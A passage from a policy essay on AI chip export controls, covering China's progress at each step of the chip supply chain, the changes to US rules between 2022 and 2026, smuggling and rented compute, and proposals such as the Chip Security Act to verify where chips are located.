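The owner's absolute position could improve over the same three years. Even if better software and smaller models only doubled each chip's useful work every year, the remaining chips would do about six times as much work after three years as the full stock did at the start. Law's observation that things last only while people maintain them applies to chips, but a government waiting for a rival's chips to wear out would probably wait many years.

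### Which uses a chip control can limit

Chip controls can't prevent small-scale use of a finished model. GLM-5.3, the model that turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks, has about 744 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter it needs about 370 gigabytes of memory, so a single server with eight H100s can run it. Anyone who already has such a server, or can rent one for a few days, needs no new chips, and one or two spare chips would keep the server running for years. To limit this kind of use, governments have to rely on keeping the weights secret, where that is still possible, and on better defences.

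Mass use is different because a million agents need tens of thousands of recent chips, which nobody can buy unnoticed. A control can prevent a service of that size from starting or growing, but only if it takes effect before the chips are delivered. If ByteDance had already installed its 36,000 B200s, a ban on further sales would still leave it with enough for hundreds of thousands of agents, and better software would increase that number each year.

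Controls can also limit an owner's ability to replace its models with newer ones, but only if it cannot download replacements and has to train its own. A country cut off from new chips would fall behind much faster if companies elsewhere also stopped publishing their models' weights.

The uncertain cases in between are criminal groups, companies and small states that want a few hundred or a few thousand agents. They need between a dozen and a few hundred chips, which may be too many to obtain casually and too few for a regulator to notice. Whether controls will still affect them in three years depends on how fast the number of chips needed falls, and existing measurements don't show this directly. Prices reflect new chips and competition as well as software, and test scores don't show how many users a machine can serve.

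Artificial Analysis's AA-AgentPerf benchmark provides part of what is needed. It replays real coding sessions to measure how many agents a system can support per megawatt at an acceptable speed. To learn about chip controls, testers would need to keep both the hardware, for instance eight H100s, and a set of difficult tasks fixed. Each year they would count how many of the tasks the server could finish in a day, once with the best model anyone can download and once with the best model from before the test began. Growth in the older model's count would show how much an isolated owner gains from better software alone, and the difference between the two counts would show how much depends on new models from outside. If the older model's count grew tenfold a year, a group with eight chips could soon do the work that takes eighty today, and chip controls would stop constraining medium-sized users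 within a few years.

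## Can the chip supply chain be rebuilt outside the controls?

Chip controls limit a buyer only while it can't get comparable chips elsewhere. China has the strongest reason to look for another supplier, and the money and engineers to try making the chips itself, so its progress is the best test of how long the American controls can last.

The obstacles differ from one step of the supply chain to the next.

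| Step | Who leads | Main Chinese companies | China's main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and software | Nvidia | Huawei | Practised skill, mostly in software |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Langdao Silex (light sources) | The machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC | SMIC | Machines and practised skill |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, XMC | Too little production so far |
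| Packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | Practised skill with large chips |
| Installation and servicing | Nvidia | Huawei | Practised skill with very large systems |

Raw materials matter less for AI chips than they did for the atomic bomb. The closest equivalent to enriched uranium is high-bandwidth memory, which is a manufactured product.

### Design and software

Huawei, a telecoms company, is China's leading designer of AI chips. In a 2026 analysis of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI found that the company's best current chip, the Ascend 950, does 8-bit calculations about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Huawei compares better on inference, which often depends more on memory bandwidth. The better version of the Ascend 950 has half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B300 and probably costs about half as much.

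Software is a greater weakness. Developers rely on Nvidia's CUDA software to divide work among chips and keep them busy. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

Nvidia built its lead by working with demanding customers for years and fixing the problems they found. Chinese developers who are short of chips now have a good reason to work with Huawei in the same way. This may be the weakness Huawei can fix soonest through practice, because no foreign government can withhold that practice.

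### Lithography

A chip factory builds transistors in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML makes them, and Chinese companies can't buy them.

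SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. It prints finer patterns by splitting a single layer across several passes. This technique, called multipatterning, makes production slower and more expensive, and each pass can introduce errors.

China has begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, an advanced type with water between the lens and the wafer, as Li reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (2026). The machines are moving towards limited commercial use.

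EUV is much further off. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype 15-watt EUV light source (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). The company claimed that 90 per cent of the parts were Chinese and that mass production was three to five years away. A light source is only one part of a lithography machine, and this one is far too weak for commercial use. The experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suggested that such announcements were partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless.

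### Fabrication and yield

SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20 per cent denser, and TSMC's chips to stay roughly twice as dense as SMIC's until at least 2030. A teardown of a Huawei phone chip made with N+3 also found a large gap in energy efficiency (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

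Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that SMIC also has substantially lower yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work) than TSMC on equivalent processes. It cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three at TSMC for similar processes. Much of the difference probably comes from TSMC's greater practice at finding out why chips fail and adjusting hundreds of production steps. SMIC's lack of EUV machines can't fully explain it, since TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips with DUV.

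Low yields hurt AI chips more than phone chips because AI chips are bigger. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from the wafer, and a large die is more likely to contain a defect:

share of dies that work = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 mm² with a yield of 70 per cent. That implies about 0.0026 defects per mm², which would give these yields for larger dies:

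| Die | Area | Share that work |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% |
| Ascend 950 (two per chip) | about 400 mm² | 35% |
| Ascend 910C (two per chip) | about 665 mm² | 18% |
| Near the largest possible | 800 mm² | 12% |

The 70 per cent figure is an assumption, but the pattern helps explain why Huawei used smaller dies in its newest chip. At this defect rate, smaller dies would double the working silicon from each wafer, but they also make the chip less powerful.

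Chipmakers can learn from every wafer, whereas the nuclear weapons designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed learned from rare and expensive tests. Chipmakers' skill therefore grows much faster if their factories are busy. SMIC's factories ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*).

### Memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory dies placed right beside the logic dies, which do the calculations. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in volume, and Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best.

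In late 2024, before American controls on HBM took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei has designed the Ascend 950 around the shortage. One version, the 950PR, uses slower memory that is easier to get in China. It is meant for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth. Huawei saves its HBM for the other version, the 950DT.

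Analysts disagree about whether memory or fabrication holds China back more. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) blame SMIC's limited capacity. But in 2025 SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and would no longer limit Ascend production.

A rough calculation supports SemiAnalysis, at least for Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which need 2.14 million dies. A standard wafer has room for about 140 dies of that size, and about 50 would work at a yield of 35 per cent:

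2.14 million ÷ 50 ÷ 12 months ≈ 3,600 wafers a month

That is 6 per cent of the forecast capacity. Even if the true yield were a third of the assumed figure, Huawei would need less than a fifth of the capacity. Phone chips and other products also use these production lines, so smaller designers may well be unable to get enough wafers, but memory seems to be the tighter limit for Huawei.

### Packaging and stacking

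Packaging joins the logic and memory into a finished chip. This is China's strongest step in manufacturing, because its companies have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. They can still import most of the machines for hybrid bonding, which joins two dies face to face through tiny copper pads. Besi, the leading maker of one type of hybrid bonding machine, earned 27 per cent of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 per cent in the fourth quarter.

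Huawei plans to use hybrid bonding to stack one logic die on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports that this raised the transistor density of its 2026 phone chip by 54 per cent. Stacking AI chips is much harder because they produce far more heat and because both dies have to work, which is less likely with larger dies. At the yields above, about half of stacks of two phone dies would work, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of stacks of two 800 mm² dies.

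Huawei therefore intends to gain experience with LogicFolding in phone chips before bringing it to Ascend chips in 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack denser dies in 2028.

Law argued that whether an obstacle holds depends on the forces people bring against it, as the Portuguese found at Cape Bojador. Huawei can't remove the ban on EUV machines, but it can work around the ban with multipatterning, bigger packages and stacked dies, as long as somebody is willing to pay the extra cost.

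### Installation and servicing

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 GPUs so that each can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei already sells a system of 384 chips and plans to ship one with up to 8,192 this year. In the larger system, data travelling between distant chips shares connections and may be delayed. Huawei hasn't published measurements that show how much this matters.

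China has not yet built a datacentre near the size of the largest American ones. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that Huawei's Ascend datacentre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest datacentre.

Lithography machines also need spare parts and specialist engineers for years after delivery, so foreign suppliers retain some influence over the machines SMIC already has.

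### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's production by working out how many chips each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Foreign memory therefore goes into about a third of the 1.5 million chips. Together, the 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100s in rated speed. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s, or about 26 times as much computing power. The practical gap is probably wider, because rated speed doesn't account for memory, connections or software.

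Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of the year, which is broadly consistent with this estimate. The figure is from AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), which takes it from a Reuters report on data from the research firm IDC. To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would need to ship about 930,000 in the second half.

Huawei's plans are more impressive than its output. In 2025 Gulf News carried a Bloomberg report, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, that the company would roughly double production of its leading AI chip in 2026. Its total production did nearly double, from 800,000 units, but half of the new total is the version with slower memory. In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that the company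 also admitted supply could not keep up with demand.

DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a single site in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). That would equal half of Epoch AI's estimate of the chip's production for the year.

The gap is even larger if Huawei can use only Chinese HBM. Epoch AI divides it into the amount of usable HBM each company has and the computing power each builds around a gigabyte of it:

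2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

China's memory supply is catching up quickly, but Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, which cancels out much of the gain. On these figures, Huawei would produce the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. An optimistic scenario for Chinese memory gives 12 to 18 million in 2030, well below the nearly 100 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

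America also has chip suppliers other than Nvidia. Epoch AI found that Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice Huawei's estimated output for the whole year.

### China's share of the world's computing power

Estimates of China's share of AI compute vary because they count different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) added up the performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset and found about 75 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* presents a newer database that uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where AI chips went. It puts the American share since 2022 at 72 per cent and China's at about 10 per cent. Customs records can miss smuggled chips, so the 10 per cent figure may be too low.

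A third method gives a similar answer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, or 13 per cent of the 15.7 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimated worldwide in late 2025. The smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the total is also uncertain.

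In September 2026, the Chinese engineer Wu Hequan put China's share much higher, at 21 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for the United States, according to Li Xuanmin (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*. But his figure covers computing capacity in general and may include many ordinary servers, which are of little use for training large models.

China's target suggests the gap will last. Hart reports that the industry ministry wants 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2030. If that means 16-bit operations, that is the capacity of about 10 million H100s, less than half of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2026.

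Export controls explain only part of this difference. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said Chinese AI laboratories were short of compute because of both the controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. China would probably have less compute than the United States even if its companies could buy any chip they wanted.

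### Do the controls slow China or speed it up?

Some people take this evidence to show that the controls have delayed Chinese chipmakers by years and still limit them. Others think the controls gave those chipmakers the customers and money to build a rival supply chain, which shortens the time the controls will be effective.

Chinese developers' choices support the first reading. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* showed that most of their important models up to 2024 used Western chips. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that domestic chips have since passed half of the Chinese market, but that Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models. If Huawei's chips were good and plentiful enough, DeepSeek would not have gone back to Nvidia, and there would be much less demand for smuggled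 chips.

The second reading also has good evidence. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of new AI computing power after tighter controls interrupted Nvidia's official exports, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. James says sanctions give SMIC a captive market. SMIC's profit nearly tripled in the second quarter of 2026 and more than doubled in the third. Hart says some Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when they could get a licence. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that industry observers consider the move to domestic chips irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. That article appeared in the *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Chinese state, which has an interest in Washington believing this claim.

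However, high profits don't show that China is making many more advanced chips. When factories are nearly full, new customers first push up prices, and SMIC has raised its wafer prices. The extra money increases output only when the company can buy or build more machines and learn to use them. IFP, an American think tank, therefore rejects the argument that selling Nvidia chips to China would hold Huawei back. It says controls on chipmaking equipment already prevent Huawei from producing at scale, and Beijing would create demand for domestic chips anyway. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the American controls on AI chips.

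Bans on chips and chipmaking machines also affect China's industry differently. A ban on Nvidia's chips sends customers to Huawei. Banning ASML's best machines creates a market for Chinese toolmakers, but it also makes it harder for Huawei to supply those customers. The claim that controls undermine themselves is therefore more convincing for chips than for lithography, where China has money and demand but still no EUV machine.

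Memory provides the best evidence that the controls are speeding up substitution. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. This would be a very fast response to controls that took effect around the start of 2025, although booming demand would have encouraged CXMT to enter the market anyway.

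On balance, the controls still constrain China and probably will until about 2030, but they limit the amount of AI work it can do more than the kind. Together, Huawei's 2026 chips could on paper perform about 3 × 10^27 operations in 100 days at 40 per cent of their top speed, about six times what xAI used for Grok 4. Huawei's software and the connections between its chips would have to work much better than they did for DeepSeek. If they do, China can train frontier models on its own chips, but it will remain far behind in how many it can train and how many people and agents it can serve.

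### What to watch

The figures for 2027 will be especially useful, because it should be the first full year without the stockpile of foreign HBM. These developments would show whether the chokepoint is weakening:

- **Domestic HBM.** Chinese HBM supports only about 240,000 Ascend chips in 2026. If Huawei ships well over a million chips with Chinese HBM in 2027 or 2028, memory will no longer be the chokepoint. If its output falls when the stockpile runs out, the controls are still working.
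- **Training by choice.** A leading Chinese developer that trains a frontier model entirely on Ascend chips, when it could have used Nvidia's, would show that Huawei has solved its software problem. A developer that uses Ascend only for inference would not.
- **Yield and speed at SMIC.** Its production time of eight months should fall towards TSMC's three as its staff gain experience. If it stays the same while factories are busy, the obstacle is more likely to be the equipment.
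- **Chinese lithography machines in daily use.** What matters for DUV is how many wafers SMIC processes on domestic machines. For EUV it is a complete machine that prints commercial chips, since a prototype light source says little about when that will happen.
- **Huawei's share of new computing power.** Output of 1 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028 would match Epoch AI's forecast for a Huawei that relies on Chinese HBM. A share of 10 per cent without large-scale smuggling would mean that the rival supply chain is growing much faster than expected.

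## What it takes to keep the controls in force

Chip controls need people to enforce them, as Law's prison needed guards. They have to decide who gets a licence, find out what buyers do with the chips and prosecute buyers who lie. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security is responsible for most of this work, and its instructions have changed direction several times since 2022.

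### Four years of changes

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required to sell China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Wider limits on both | Tighter |
| December 2024 | New limits on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter, but never enforced |
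| April 2025 | Halt to sales of Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announcement that the AI Diffusion Rule would not apply | Looser |
| July 2025 | Permission to sell the H20 again | Looser |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell the faster H200 | Looser |
| January 2026 | Easier review of some licence applications | Looser |
| May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | Tighter |
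| November 2026 | Rule on overseas datacentres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

The early changes to the controls mostly closed gaps. Nvidia responded to the 2022 limits by designing chips for China with connections slow enough that the limits did not apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap a year later with rules meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly than an H100 but has enough memory bandwidth to be good at inference.

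The bureau can control chips made in Taiwan because American law covers some foreign goods made with American technology. The Federal Register's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended that coverage to more goods.

The reversals of 2025 had little to do with technology. In April the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped the sales, and in July it said it would grant licences for the same chip. In December President Trump also allowed sales of the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20. Nvidia agreed to give the government 25 per cent of the revenue, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). Since January, officials have considered H200 applications case by case under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision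 to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have applied to model weights as well as chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes a new control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule removed the export classification created for those weights. American export policy therefore relies more on hardware controls than it would have under the Diffusion Rule, even though weights are much easier to move than chips.

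Dropping the rule also caused confusion because parts of it had restated older guidance, and companies no longer knew whether that guidance applied. On 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced chips wherever the company is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months before that. Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap.

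### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies this rule to datacentres anywhere in the world that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under American arms embargoes, including China. The rule took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026, but datacentres that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. News reports have described the rule in different ways. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead says that it restricts sales to datacentres in the embargoed countries, and that companies with pending sales have 90 days to get licences.

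The rule allows this business when officials approve an application on its merits, so how strict the rule is will depend on who reviews the applications.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic:

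989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the faster B200s. ByteDance's project in Malaysia, with 36,000 B200s, is more than a hundred times the threshold. But a Chinese company could rent 330 B200s without triggering the requirement, and at the rate SemiAnalysis measured, they could run about 8,000 coding agents at once.

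A company might also rent smaller amounts of compute from several operators. The rule adds up the chips in "linked" datacentres, meaning sites networked to share work and data as a unified whole. This clearly covers one operator with several connected buildings, but it is less clear whether it covers ten unrelated operators when a customer uses a method like DiLoCo to train one model across all of them and stays below the threshold at each.

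The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. This exemption could be large for a company like ByteDance, because choosing videos is central to TikTok. A customer can use the same chips to recommend videos and train a language model on the same day, so an operator who relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running.

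Much of the enforcement therefore falls to private companies. Datacentre operators, chip exporters and foreign chip manufacturers must investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. A seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, which in American export law includes deliberately ignoring obvious signs of it. The bureau says it may impose import restrictions or tighter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion.

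### Smuggling, rented chips and a small agency

Epoch AI estimates that about 660,000 H100 equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips typically pass through a company in a third country that can buy them legally and then resells or forwards them. A datacentre company can also keep the chips and rent them to Chinese customers, which was often legal before November 2026. Smuggling and renting can look alike from the outside, since both start with a large order from a foreign datacentre company.

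The best-known case is Megaspeed, a datacentre company in Singapore. Johnson cites reports that one of its executives helped arrange $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. American intelligence officials appear to suspect that the company has links to the Chinese government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sen. Tim Scott calls on Lutnick and Huang to testify*. These suspicions remain allegations. The FBI opened an investigation into the executive's relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang resigned in November 2026, but Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later. After hearing from senior government officials, the board said he posed no risk to national security.

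The case also shows how small the enforcement agency is compared with the trade it oversees. In 2025 the bureau had a budget of about $191 million to cover every controlled technology, from chips to aircraft parts. Megaspeed's reported deals were worth more than sixty times that. A single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia, a region that includes four of the five countries where the new rule requires licences because of the risk of diversion. One officer can visit a few suspicious addresses but can't keep a running count of the chips in Malaysian datacentres.

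### Approved sales and a reluctant buyer

Legal sales could matter more than smuggling. From December 2025 to May 2026, the US administration approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report on figures released by a House committee, says 150,000 of them were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Pentagon's list of firms it accuses of working with China's military.

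If most of these chips were H200s, which are as fast as H100s, six months of approvals covered about as much computing power as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. They also covered more than Epoch's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled to China by the end of 2025.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November 2026, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Two of them said he had told staff to approve some sales over the objections of other departments, Stanciuc writes. The sources are anonymous, but their account is consistent with the large number of approvals. Officials pressed to decide quickly have less time to check who a buyer is.

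Many of the chips never arrived, and the licences are listed as "Approved, not shipped" in the committee's records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). H200s piled up in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding its own approvals. Chinese regulators had already discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025. In November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped selling the licensed chips to China, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) also reports.

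Beijing was therefore limiting China's supply of American chips, as the US export controls were meant to do, but for its own reasons. It wants Chinese companies to depend on Chinese chips, and large imports of H200s would take customers from Huawei. But Beijing could change its policy whenever Chinese developers needed the chips badly enough, so low legal imports in 2026 are weak evidence of how well the American controls work. China has objected strongly to the restrictions it did not choose. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate the day after the remote-access rule appeared.

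### Finding out where a chip is

Inspection is the oldest method, and it needs fewer visits to individual chips than one might expect. If a tenth of a site's chips are missing and an inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96 per cent

If only one chip in a hundred is missing, the inspector needs to check about 300 for similar confidence. This holds only if the owner cannot predict the sample or borrow chips to fill the gaps before the visit. Sampling also doesn't show whether a Chinese customer is using the chips.

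A location check uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the time for the reply sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. If a server in Singapore gets the reply in 10 milliseconds:

200,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

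If a chip replies quickly enough to a server in Singapore, it cannot be in China, because even the Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is much less informative, because the chip may be in China or in Singapore with a poor connection. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is near its declared location, but it cannot prove that the chip has been moved elsewhere. It also needs enough trusted servers near the world's datacentres.

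The check also depends on the chip's key staying secret. If someone extracts the key, a computer in Singapore can answer on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. In a process called attestation, the manufacturer builds a unique key into each chip and certifies it. The chip can then sign a statement of its identity and the firmware it is running, so that a distant customer can tell whether somebody has altered the firmware. Nvidia's H100 already does this. But engineers designed the feature mainly so that people who rent a chip could trust it. An owner determined to fool a regulator has physical access to the chip and could spend months attacking it.

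Metering would go further and count the work a chip does. One H100 at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 1.2 × 10^22 operations a year. A thousand of them would take nearly ten months to reach 10^25, the European Union's threshold, and a regulator adding up their signed totals could see them approach it. To tell training from inference, the regulator would also need records of traffic between chips or samples of the software, which customers would be reluctant to share.

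| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Whether the chips are at the declared site | Staff and access | Usable now |
| Location check | That a chip is within a certain distance of a server | Stolen keys, disconnected chips | Feasible, but unproven at scale |
| Attestation | Which chip is answering and what firmware it runs | Physical attacks by the owner | Built into recent chips, but not for this purpose |
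| Metering | How much work a chip has done | Tampering, no information about purpose | Needs development |
| Workload checks | Whether a customer is training a model | Confidential data and disguised work | Needs the most development |

A regulator can use the methods closest to deployment to find out where chips are. The November rule also depends on who is using the chips and for what, which those methods cannot establish.

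### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters verify where advanced chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, which *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes. Within a year of becoming law, it would require the Commerce Department to mandate a security mechanism on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to give reliable evidence of whether someone has diverted the chip.

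Under the act, the department could choose the mechanism. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals among the options. A company attestation is a signed declaration, which is much weaker than a cryptographic statement from the chip. The act could therefore lead to a worldwide network of location checks, or only require companies to submit a new form.

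Rehman, who has no legal training, also points out that the text calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or unannounced. The inspection arithmetic above shows why that matters. The mechanism also need only use techniques that were feasible when the act became law, so officials could not use this provision to demand anything invented later. The provision would not cover chips already installed abroad unless somebody moved or sold them.

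The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. In mid-November, Newsroom America had listed it as one of three chip bills being considered for the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the first time. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, says that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill. The most important, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The defence bill's final text will determine whether the Chip Security Act is included and how much of it remains.

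### Objections to putting checks in chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who co-sponsors the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could implement the measures. The representatives put nothing in writing, Nvidia did not comment, and Foster has an interest in the measures being seen as feasible. Still, the underlying method is simple enough that cost and reliability seem larger obstacles than feasibility.

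Nvidia objected on security grounds in August 2025, saying that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and should not have any. A hidden way to disable chips would be valuable to criminals and hostile governments, because hospitals and banks use the same hardware as AI developers. A location check that only requires a chip to sign a random number gives nobody the power to turn the chip off, as supporters can point out, but a smuggler can avoid the check by taking the chip offline. The regulator then learns that the chip has stopped responding, but the chip keeps working. Making chips shut down when they stop responding would solve this problem, but it would also create the kill switch that Nvidia warned about. Congress could reasonably accept the weaker version, which helps investigators decide which shipments to look into and would do much less harm if it failed.

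Privacy is easier to protect when a check collects less information. A regulator can confirm that a chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore without learning its street address or seeing any customer's data. Metering reveals more, since competitors could infer a good deal about a company's plans from its total chip use. Workload checks reveal the most, and the recommender exemption already gives regulators a reason to want them.

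Buyers may also distrust any American mechanism. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip, after American lawmakers had called for tracking. Buyers in Malaysia or Brazil might share this concern and prefer Huawei, if Huawei had chips to spare. It would help to publish the design, let independent experts test it, and let a buyer's own government run some of the servers. But buyers would still have to trust that the factory followed the published design, which outsiders can hardly check on a chip with billions of transistors.

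### Whether political will is the weakest part

This history gives a lot of support to the argument that politics is the main weakness. The H20 went from forbidden to permitted in three months without any technical change. Approvals for H200s covered more chips than smugglers are thought to have moved in years. Nvidia reportedly thinks location checks are feasible, but they were still optional a year and a half after Congress first considered them.

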